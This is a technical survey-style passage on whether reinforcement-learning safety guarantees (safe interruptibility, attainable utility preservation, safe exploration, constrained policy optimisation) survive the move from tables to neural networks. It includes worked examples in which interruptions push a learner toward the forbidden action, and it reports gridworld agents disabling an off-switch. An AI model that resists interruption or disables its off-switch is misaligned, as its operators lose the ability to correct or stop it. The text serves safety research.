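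Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for linear learners with a modified target network. Their method also penalises large weights and restricts how far the weights can move. A standard DQN lacks these safeguards, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Gradient and emphatic methods

An ordinary TD update treats its target as fixed, although changing the weights also changes the target. Gradient TD takes this into account by following the gradient of a well-defined error. For this it needs a second set of weights, which tracks the average difference between targets and estimates. If these weights keep up when the learner updates only A in the two-state example, each update is

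w ← w[1 − α(2γ − 1)²].

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.936, so 100 updates shrink w to about a thousandth of its original size.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, describe the deadly triad as one of the central challenges of the past three decades. They proved that gradient TD converges with probability 1 even when it uses eligibility traces, which pass each update back to earlier states. They say earlier work on gradient TD with traces needed extra restrictions that biased the result. Their theorem applies to finite MDPs with linear features. It requires the policy being evaluated and the policy that produces the data to be fixed, and the data-producing policy must give every action a positive probability.

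A safely interruptible agent doesn't meet these conditions, because its own policy becomes greedy while the probability of obeying interruptions rises to 1. Off-policy methods that estimate state values also have a practical problem, because they weight each update by an importance ratio that can be large. This ratio is the action's probability under the policy being learned divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. If an agent would always choose the ordinary action but operators interrupt it 99% of the time, the ratio for that action is 1/0.01 = 100.

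In the interrupted two-state example, this weighting would restore the balance between A and B on average. But with α = 0.1, a single uninterrupted visit to B would change w to −39w. The learner would need much smaller steps, and the ratio would grow as the interruption probability approached 1. Ghiassian and colleagues note that large ratios make updates noisy and slow down learning.

Convergence doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. Ghiassian and colleagues point out that if the policy that collects the data differs greatly from the policy being evaluated, the estimates may be arbitrarily poor compared with the best that the features allow. Emphatic TD addresses this by giving more weight to states that the evaluated policy would visit more often. It also has convergence proofs for linear features.

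According to Ghiassian and colleagues, nobody had successfully demonstrated gradient TD on Atari or any other large-scale problem by 2018. Liu and colleagues cite later work that applies variants of emphatic TD in deep reinforcement learning.

### Layer normalisation and classification losses

Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer so that their size is similar for every input. In the two-state example, the feature is 1 in A and 2 in B. If the learner rescaled both to 1, both estimates would be w, and each update of A would multiply w by 1 − α(1 − γ), or 0.99, so w would shrink even if the learner never updated B. With many states and features, equal sizes may not be enough to keep learning stable, because updates from different transitions can still interact.

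*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that TD learning can converge with suitably regularised networks that use layer normalisation, even on off-policy data and without a target network. It also introduces PQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm that needs neither a target network nor a replay buffer. The theorem goes further than the linear results because it applies to neural networks. But it only establishes that learning converges, and a network can still converge to estimates that rank its actions wrongly.

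With a classification loss, the network outputs probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number, and the estimate is the average of the ranges weighted by those probabilities. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) reports that this improved performance in Atari games, robotic manipulation and chess. The estimate can't exceed the top range, so it can't grow without bound. However, if the ranges went up to 100 and the true value was 0, the estimate could still rise to 100 and stay there. The evidence for this method is experimental, with no proof that the estimates converge to the right values.

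| Method | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Standard target network | No general guarantee; the two-state example still diverges |
| Modified target network | Convergence for linear learners with penalised and restricted weights |
| Gradient TD | Convergence for linear features and fixed policies |
| Emphatic TD | Convergence for linear features |
| Layer normalisation | Convergence of TD learning for suitably regularised networks |
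| Classification loss | No convergence proof |

Hanna still taught in a university course in autumn 2025 that off-policy methods often lack stability and convergence results because of the deadly triad. Even a proof of stability wouldn't establish safe interruptibility, because a stable network can still rank actions wrongly if frequent interruptions shift the errors in its shared weights.

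## What happens to a state-by-state safety argument when states share parameters?

The safety proof for Q-learning doesn't carry over to a neural Q-learner, even one whose weights converge, because it relies on separate table entries, whose final values don't depend on how often the learner updates them. When states share weights, the final estimates are a compromise between states. This compromise depends on the visit distribution, meaning how often each state and action appears in the training data. Interruptions alter this distribution, so they can change the learned policy even if the update rule doesn't depend on whether a step was interrupted.

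### One value for two states

This example is invented for illustration. An agent starts each episode in state A or state B, equally often, and makes a single move. "Right" earns 0.6 in both states, while "left" earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner keeps one value for each action and uses it in both states. Since the episode ends after one move, the target is just the reward, with no bootstrapping.

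The value for "left" settles at the average reward of all left moves in the data. If half of them happened in A, this average is 0.5, so the agent goes right everywhere and earns 0.6.

Now suppose the operators don't want the agent to go left in B. They override three quarters of its attempts there and make it go right instead. The learner records the executed action, as the proof for Q-learning requires. For every four left moves in A, the data now contain one in B, and the shared value becomes

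(4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.8.

The agent now prefers "left" in both states, including the one where the operators tried to prevent it.

| Learner | "Left" in A | "Left" in B | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, with or without overrides | 1 | 0 | Left in A, right in B |
| Shared value, no overrides | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right in both |
| Shared value, three quarters overridden | 0.8 | 0.8 | Left in both |

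If the operators override a fraction p of the attempts in B, the shared value is 1/(2 − p), which exceeds 0.6 when p is greater than 1/3.

An off-policy method doesn't help, because a one-move episode has no next action, so Q-learning and Sarsa make identical updates. The learner also satisfies El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition on single updates, because the interruptions affect only the mix of states. Importance ratios would restore the value of 0.5 by counting each remaining left move in B four times, but they become very large when operators override almost every attempt.

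### The agent's own choices change the data too

Even without interruptions, a learner can settle on the worse of two policies because its current policy determines where its estimates are accurate. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows this with two short paths from a starting state. The left path goes through B, then D, and earns 0 in total. The right path goes through C, then E, and earns 2. The learner uses one value estimate for both B and E, and another for both C and D. It chooses a path by comparing its estimates for B and C.

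| State | True value | Estimate if the agent always goes left | Estimate if the agent always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, on the left path | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C, on the right path | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| D, on the left path | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| E, on the right path | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A learner that always goes left has exact values for B and D, but its estimate of −1 for C comes from D. A learner that always goes right has exact values for C and E, but its estimate of 3 for B comes from E. In both cases B looks better than C. The learner therefore ends up on the left path whatever policy it starts with, even though its estimates are correct in every state it visits.

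Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods on this problem 30 times each, and all three consistently settled on the worse path. One of the actor-critic methods trained its critic on complete observed returns, so bootstrapping can't be the cause. REINFORCE avoids this failure because it follows the gradient of the return itself.

When Young and Sutton put the rewards in a different order, the learner stayed on whichever path it already favoured. It moved to the worse path if at most a quarter of its data came from the better one. They didn't study interruptions, but operators could easily push an agent below that threshold by overriding its moves early in training. A mostly greedy agent would then stay on the worse path after the interruptions ended, earning 0 instead of 2. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility requires this difference to shrink to zero.

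Shared weights can also make Q-learning's targets unattainable. Q-learning takes the maximum in the target as if the agent will choose the best action in every later state, but no single setting of the weights may produce all those choices. With one shared value for "left", for example, no greedy policy goes left in A and right in B. Young and Sutton relate their examples to this problem, which Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named delusional bias.

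### Does a larger network solve the problem?

A network with enough capacity can represent a value of 1 for "left" in A and 0 in B, and those values give zero error however often each state appears in the data.

Young and Sutton tested this by training DQNs on versions of their problems in which every state had its own range of inputs. With four hidden units, the network learned to perform well on every problem, though very slowly on the one described in the table above. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on that problem settled on values that favoured the worse path, and the other seven kept switching between paths. On the problem with two stable outcomes, the two-unit network still eventually found the better path in all 30 runs.

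The objection is therefore right about worlds that are small compared with the network. Young and Sutton point out that these worlds include common benchmarks. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the weights of a leading agent at the time could take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. Young and Sutton expect agents to face worlds much larger than their networks as tasks become more sophisticated.

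Capacity also guarantees only that a correct solution exists, not that training will find it. Suppose the learner in the invented example estimates the value of "left" as 2w + u in A and 2w + v in B. The weight w is shared, but u and v let the learner represent both true values exactly. All weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

1. Each update in A halves the error there and moves the estimate for B by four fifths as much. Once the agent has learned that "left" is worth 1 in A, its estimate for B is 0.8, although it has never gone left in B.
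2. This is above 0.6, so the agent tries to go left in B. The first attempt that the operators don't override lowers the estimate for B to 0.4, but also lowers the estimate for A to 0.68.
3. Further training in A corrects the estimate there and pulls the estimate for B back up to about 0.66.
4. After a second uninterrupted attempt and more training in A, the estimate for B is about 0.54, and the agent finally prefers "right".

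If operators override 99% of the agent's attempts, it needs about 200 attempts to get two that they don't override. A table entry for "left" in state B that started at 0 would have been correct from the beginning.

Researchers call it interference when an update for one state disturbs the estimate for another. In this example the disturbance is temporary, because the estimates converge to 1 and 0. With bootstrapping, however, the targets in A may keep changing throughout training, and each change of 0.5 would move the estimate for B by 0.4. The agent can correct B only when the operators let it act there.

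Young and Sutton likewise expect that interruptions could affect very large networks, since in practice no algorithm fits the values perfectly. More capacity makes the tabular argument more plausible, but doesn't restore the guarantee that interruptions leave the learned values unchanged.

### How accurate do the estimates need to be?

A greedy agent needs only to rank its actions correctly, so it can tolerate some error in its value estimates. How much it can tolerate depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value. The estimate for the best action may be too low by ε and the estimate for another action too high by ε, so the ranking can change once 2ε exceeds the gap.

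The same reasoning limits how much reward the agent loses. The action it picks has a true value at most 2ε below that of the best action. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the total loss is at most

2ε + γ·2ε + γ²·2ε + … = 2ε/(1 − γ).

Q-learning compares single actions and assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose the agent in the off-switch environment ignores interruptions. If it can turn back after one step towards the button, that step lowers the return by only 2 points, before discounting. An error of slightly more than 1 point in each estimate could then make the agent take that step. The direct route and the detour over the button differ by about 4 points, so a learner that compared whole routes could choose the wrong one if each estimate were off by slightly more than 2 points.

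The loss bound is too loose to be useful here. *AI Safety Gridworlds* trained its agents with a discount of 0.99, so for ε = 1 the bound is 200 points, but the best and worst possible episodes differ by only about 150 points.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a small gap between the values of two actions makes a wrong choice more likely, but also means that the wrong choice loses less reward. This is usually reassuring, but only about harm that the reward function penalizes. An agent that presses the button by mistake loses 4 points, even though it leaves its operators without an off-switch. When a safe action and an unsafe one earn almost the same reward, a network can get nearly the maximum reward and still choose the unsafe action.

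The bound also requires ε to hold in every state, and Young and Sutton, citing earlier work by Munos, say that most practical algorithms can't guarantee this. Training instead reduces the average squared error over the data. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 points allows an error of more than 3 points on an action that makes up a thousandth of the data. An agent's ordinary actions in a frequently interrupted state can easily be that rare.

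Some theorems replace accuracy in every state with a different assumption. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) proves that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy from stored data if the action gap is positive. The proof limits how often the learned policy disagrees with the optimal one, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. Mistakes in states that the optimal policy rarely reaches therefore add little to this average.

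Another approach is to widen the gap between action values. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) does this by changing Q-learning's target in ways that preserve the optimal policy, and reports much better performance. However, a wider gap can slow the correction of early mistakes. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) gives an example with a chain of states, in which one such method raised the average gap from 1.65 to 163.33 but needed 138 iterations instead of 78 to reach the optimal values. It had learned a bad policy early on because the wrong end of the chain offered a larger immediate reward. How much the gap varies from state to state may also matter. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) investigates whether large variation is what makes learning difficult at low discount factors.

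### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

In a state it has never visited, a tabular learner has only its initial values, so it acts more or less arbitrarily. A neural network bases its choice on what it learned in similar states, which can produce skilful behaviour directed at the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, all with correct reward functions.

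One definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment and that its behaviour be more probable if it is pursuing some reward function than if it is following an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small gridworld, where these probabilities could be calculated, an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck.

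Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The training levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so training did not distinguish reaching the coin from going right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

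Other games produced similar results.

- An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

The actor and the critic of a single agent can learn different goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on these values. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, leaving the positions that the critic rated highest.

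Langosco and colleagues didn't test responses to interruption, but their results give further reason to doubt that Rainbow's indifference to the off-switch would carry over to a different grid.

Later work suggests that rare training situations are part of the cause. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return. If the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most about 1% of the achievable reward, and training may stop before correcting this. Minimax regret instead minimises the expected loss in the worst case, so rare levels count as much as common ones, and the paper proves that this objective rules out the failure. In its gridworld experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random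 levels, but they didn't always find the policy that the theorem describes.

Better generalisation alone may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent that plans with a more accurate world model could pursue a wrong goal more competently. How to predict which goal an agent will adopt is still a research question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it in agents trained to pursue one goal object, or two different ones in successive stages.

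### From random goals in a table to SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a safety method that researchers first developed for tables and then adapted to neural networks. It aims to prevent side effects, such as a factory robot breaking equipment that its reward function doesn't mention. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and a Q-table for each. The agent pays a penalty for actions that change how well it could pursue these other goals, compared with doing nothing (∅):

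R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger for breaking a machine, which affects many possible goals, than for walking across the room, which affects few.

Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges with this reward. The auxiliary tables converge, so the penalty converges, and so does the agent's own table. For the auxiliary tables to converge, the error in every entry must become arbitrarily small. An auxiliary network that is accurate on average may still be wrong in the rare states where something breaks. The penalty also compares two values in the same state, so an error of ε in each can hide or create a difference of 2ε.

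They tested the method in five small gridworlds. With 30 random auxiliary rewards, a learner that used only its tables avoided side effects in four of the gridworlds. It failed the fifth, an off-switch task in which the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so doing nothing and disabling the switch have similar auxiliary values. For a goal that earns 1 point per step while the agent is running, the unscaled penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if disabling were compared with actual shutdown. More accurate values wouldn't correct this. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world passed all five tests.

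*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) observes that early work on side effects was generally limited to simple gridworlds, many of which tabular methods could solve. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduces a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The paper says AUP needs more research before anyone can use it in such large, changing environments.

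Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made that attempt in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, so they replaced the tables with networks. One network learned from 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each observation into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Another network learned Q-values for this reward over the next million steps and then stayed fixed while PPO trained the agent with the penalty. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns that had no effect on its task reward.

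| Task | Side effects compared with ordinary PPO | Reward compared with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks without using a table, though by very different amounts. A simpler method, which penalized any change to the starting position, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

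The agents in these comparisons trained on sets of eight levels and were evaluated on those same levels. In a separate test on the easiest building task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but AUP still caused fewer than PPO when every episode used a new level.

In the earlier gridworld experiments, using more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife one auxiliary reward worked well and four or eight worked badly. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain it. They did find that auxiliary rewards based on a more detailed compression of the observations were harder to learn, and suggested that the resulting Q-values were poor.

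Recent methods keep AUP's comparison with inaction but change other parts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative effects. *Conservative Agency* tested a penalty that counted only decreases in the agent's auxiliary values, and the agent disabled its off-switch because staying on didn't reduce any of them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of Q-values and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use. Its formal guarantees on how often violations occur don't rely on the convergence of a table.

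*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* raises the concern that AUP protects the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems, not during training.

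## Do guarantees of safe exploration hold for neural-network agents?

Tabular Q-learning converges only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This does no lasting harm in an ergodic world, where the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes such a world, but the assumption fails for tasks like flying a helicopter, where the agent can't recover from a crash.

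### Trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that the problem isn't specific to tabular agents. It considers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that the value of the agent's policy always approaches the best value still achievable from its current position, even if the environment is random, changes over time or contains traps.

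The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven: no policy ever gets close to receiving the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so limited that it couldn't destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

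1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times, although the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the agent tries the same thing once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, it keeps passing up the maximum reward for something clearly worse.
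4. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the starting point. So it must try the course of action infinitely often.
5. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0.

With a 1% risk per attempt, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

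The theorem doesn't apply directly to DQN or PPO, because neither is guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. But a deep agent that never stops ε-greedy exploration can have the same outcome, simply because its random moves may eventually take it over a cliff.

A safe agent therefore has to leave some things untried. AIXI, the idealised planner, may do this because it considers how much reward each experiment could lose. In a simplified example from the paper, one action always earns 0.5, and the other earns nothing until some unknown time, after which it may earn 1 forever. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever earn anything. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying it.

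Cohen and colleagues also propose an idealised agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more often it lets the mentor choose its actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disasters they want to avoid, but the mentor doesn't need to be an expert.

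Other methods use prior knowledge to judge whether states the agent hasn't visited are safe. A plain table can't do this because it doesn't share information between states. Safe exploration depends on that sharing, even though it undermined the proof of safe interruptibility.

### A high probability of getting back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return home. The agent starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition models. The belief can link different states, so that observing one piece of terrain changes the agent's estimate for another. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time would return home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief. The agent must use the same return policy for every model, since it won't know which one is true.

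Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a lower bound on the probability of return, which they compute from the average transition model with a penalty for uncertainty.

To see why the penalty is needed, suppose the only way home crosses a square that is passable with probability 0.8. If the square is blocked, it stays blocked however often the agent tries, so the true probability of return is 0.8. In the average model, every attempt has a new 0.8 chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average. The expected total penalty is therefore 0.4, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the probability of return. The bound never overstates the agent's safety, but here it puts the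 probability of failure at 0.4, twice the true value.

The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Update the belief with the latest observations.
2. Find the return policy with the highest lower bound on the probability of getting back.
3. Find the policy that explores most usefully while keeping this bound, averaged over possible recall times, at δ or above.
4. Take one action and plan again from the new position.

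Every plan is therefore δ-safe if the belief is right. But the guarantee applies to each plan separately, so a δ of 0.98 puts no useful limit on the probability of failure over thousands of steps.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, by 3,214. With δ = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one.

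### Expanding a safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm designed to keep the agent safe over the whole run. The MDP is finite and deterministic, and the agent knows where each action leads. It doesn't know the safety value r(s) of each state, and it must only visit states where r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent starts in a set of states that are known to be safe and connected to one another by safe paths.

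The proof also assumes that similar states have similar safety values. One form of this assumption is a Lipschitz bound, which limits the difference between two states to a constant L times the distance between them:

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′).

The other is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Conditioning it on measurements gives an estimate μ(s) and an uncertainty σ(s) for every state. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the function's values at different states are related. The designers must know a bound B on how irregular r can be relative to this kernel.

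The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Compute an interval μ(s) ± √β σ(s) for each state and intersect it with earlier intervals. Call its lower end l(s).
2. Certify a state s if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. Keep only certified states that the agent can reach in one step from the current set, and from which it can return through certified states.
4. Find the states where a favourable measurement could lead to new certifications. Travel to the most uncertain of them by the shortest safe path and measure it.
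5. Stop when the remaining uncertainty in these states is small enough.

With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, the agent never visits a state below the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that any algorithm could safely certify at the chosen accuracy.

This invented example shows one such expansion. Five states, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row, with neighbours a distance of 1 apart. Their true safety values are 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.6 and −0.2, and the safety threshold is 0, so only state 4 is unsafe. The agent starts in state 0, can move both ways and measures values exactly. The largest difference between neighbours is 1.8, so L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant and L = 1 is too low.

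| State measured | Its value | Lower bound for the next state, L = 2 | Lower bound for the next state, L = 1 | True value of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With L = 2, the agent certifies states 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The bound for state 4 is negative, so the agent goes no further. With L = 1, the bound for state 4 is 0.6, and the agent enters an unsafe state that it has certified as safe.

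The agent can't detect this from its data, because the differences it has measured so far (0.4, 0.4 and 0.6) are all consistent with L = 1, and repeating the measurements would only confirm them. Choosing a very high constant isn't practical either, because with L = 4 the agent couldn't certify state 1 and would never leave its starting point.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 m by 70 m map of Mars. Their simulated rover could fail on slopes above 30°, so they set the limit at 25°. In 525 iterations, it explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. The rover got stuck when they removed the requirement that it be able to return, and it attempted an unsafe move when they removed the safety threshold.

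Even this experiment departs from the theorem. The proof requires

β = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where γₜ measures how much t observations could reveal about r. At the hundredth measurement with δ = 0.05, the factor in front of γₜ is already about 130,000. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which makes the intervals hundreds of times narrower and aims at safety in each iteration instead of over the whole run. They also certified states directly from the Gaussian process, without the Lipschitz bound, and had to tune its settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

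### A region the system cannot leave

Robots have continuous states and often can't stop to choose their next action. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines safety as staying in a region from which the controller always brings the system back to its goal.

A Lyapunov function v can identify a safe region of states. It is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If, for some threshold c, every step from every non-goal state with v ≤ c lowers v, then a system that starts in the region where v ≤ c never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal.

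The assumptions are that

- the system isn't random, and its designers know Lipschitz constants for its dynamics and the controller;
- a statistical model gives error margins that hold with high probability for all states and actions at once;
- the designers have a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe near the goal.

Each round of learning has four steps.

1. Improve the policy on the learned model, with a penalty where v might not decrease.
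2. Lay a grid over the states and find the largest c for which every grid point in the region passes the test below.
3. Among actions that would keep the system in this region even in the worst case, choose the one with the most uncertain outcome.
4. Drive the system to that state using the current policy, try the action and update the model.

At a grid point x, the test requires

highest plausible v after the next step < v(x) − margin.

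The margin covers the states between grid points and grows with the Lipschitz constants and the grid spacing. For example, suppose v is 5 now, the model predicts it will be 4.2 with an error of at most 0.3, and the margin is 0.4. The point passes because 4.2 + 0.3 = 4.5 is less than 5 − 0.4 = 4.6.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified region lies inside the true safe region and exploration never leaves the certified region. If the model is a Gaussian process and some further conditions hold, the certified region also grows as far as the Lyapunov function and the chosen accuracy allow.

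In their experiment, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons controlled a simulated motor to balance a pendulum. The initial model of the pendulum had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown, control had improved greatly, and the pendulum had never fallen.

The safety theorem can cover a neural policy because the test requires only the policy's output at each grid point and a bound on how fast that output changes. The Gaussian process still modelled the dynamics. As in the Mars experiment, the researchers replaced the theoretical margins with narrower ones, so the margins held with high probability for each state separately.

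### What a network supplies instead

These guarantees require a bound on how abruptly the real system can change. Engineers can calculate a Lipschitz bound for a neural network by multiplying bounds for its layers, but this doesn't limit how abruptly the real system changes. A smooth model of a road may miss the sudden loss of grip on a patch of ice. The bound also grows quickly with depth. If each layer can at most triple a difference between inputs, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049, and the margin in Berkenkamp and colleagues' test would be far too large to certify anything.

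The proofs also need error margins that hold everywhere. Formally, some multiple β of the model's uncertainty must cover its error for every state and action:

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a).

A common substitute is an ensemble, several networks trained on the same data from different starting weights, with their disagreement serving as σ. But suppose the networks were trained only on dry roads, and all predict that a car on ice will stop in 20 metres when it needs 60. Their disagreement is 0, so no β makes the margin large enough. Recalibration can adjust the margins to match errors on test data, but it can't check them in situations missing from that data. A Gaussian process has the same weakness if its kernel is wrong, but its safety proof rests on explicitly stated assumptions about the system.

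Checking a whole state space becomes impossible in high dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, there are 10,000 points to check for a pendulum described by its angle and speed, and 10²⁴ for a robot described by 12 numbers.

A network with random weights also has no safe starting policy. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) says that ensuring safety with such a network is impractical without further prior knowledge. Designers can obtain a starting policy from a simulator or recorded data, but its safety then depends on how closely these match the real system.

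### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

Most deep learning methods use a weaker definition of safety. They model the task as a constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost below a limit d. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a policy gradient method that searches near the current policy for the best one whose predicted cost is within the limit.

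Its theorem doesn't require a table, but limits how far a single update can exceed the budget:

expected cost ≤ d + √(2κ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here κ limits the size of the update, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. The algorithm used in practice also replaces the exact quantities with estimates from samples.

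Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that CPO's guarantee holds only in expectation. A policy that incurs no cost in nine of every ten episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages 25 per episode, so it meets a budget of 25.

Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, became a standard benchmark for such methods. Its simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while limiting how often they touch hazards. Ray and colleagues found that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the constraints in nearly all the environments they tested. Even a method that meets the constraints at the end of training may have learned where the hazards are by hitting them. According to As and colleagues, CPO and the other deep algorithms for constrained MDPs don't ensure safety during learning.

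### Scalable methods and their proofs

ActSafe is an attempt to combine a proof like SafeMDP's with deep learning. It keeps a set of plausible world models and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of them. At first, it chooses safe policies that visit the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain, which reduces the uncertainty and lets it accept more policies. It then maximises reward.

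The ActSafe paper by As and colleagues proves that, with high probability, its algorithm stays within the expected-cost budget in every episode and finds a near-optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof uses a Gaussian process and assumes Lipschitz dynamics and a safe initial policy. In pendulum and cart-pole tasks with a Gaussian process, ActSafe incurred no costs during learning, while a version that ignored model uncertainty did incur costs.

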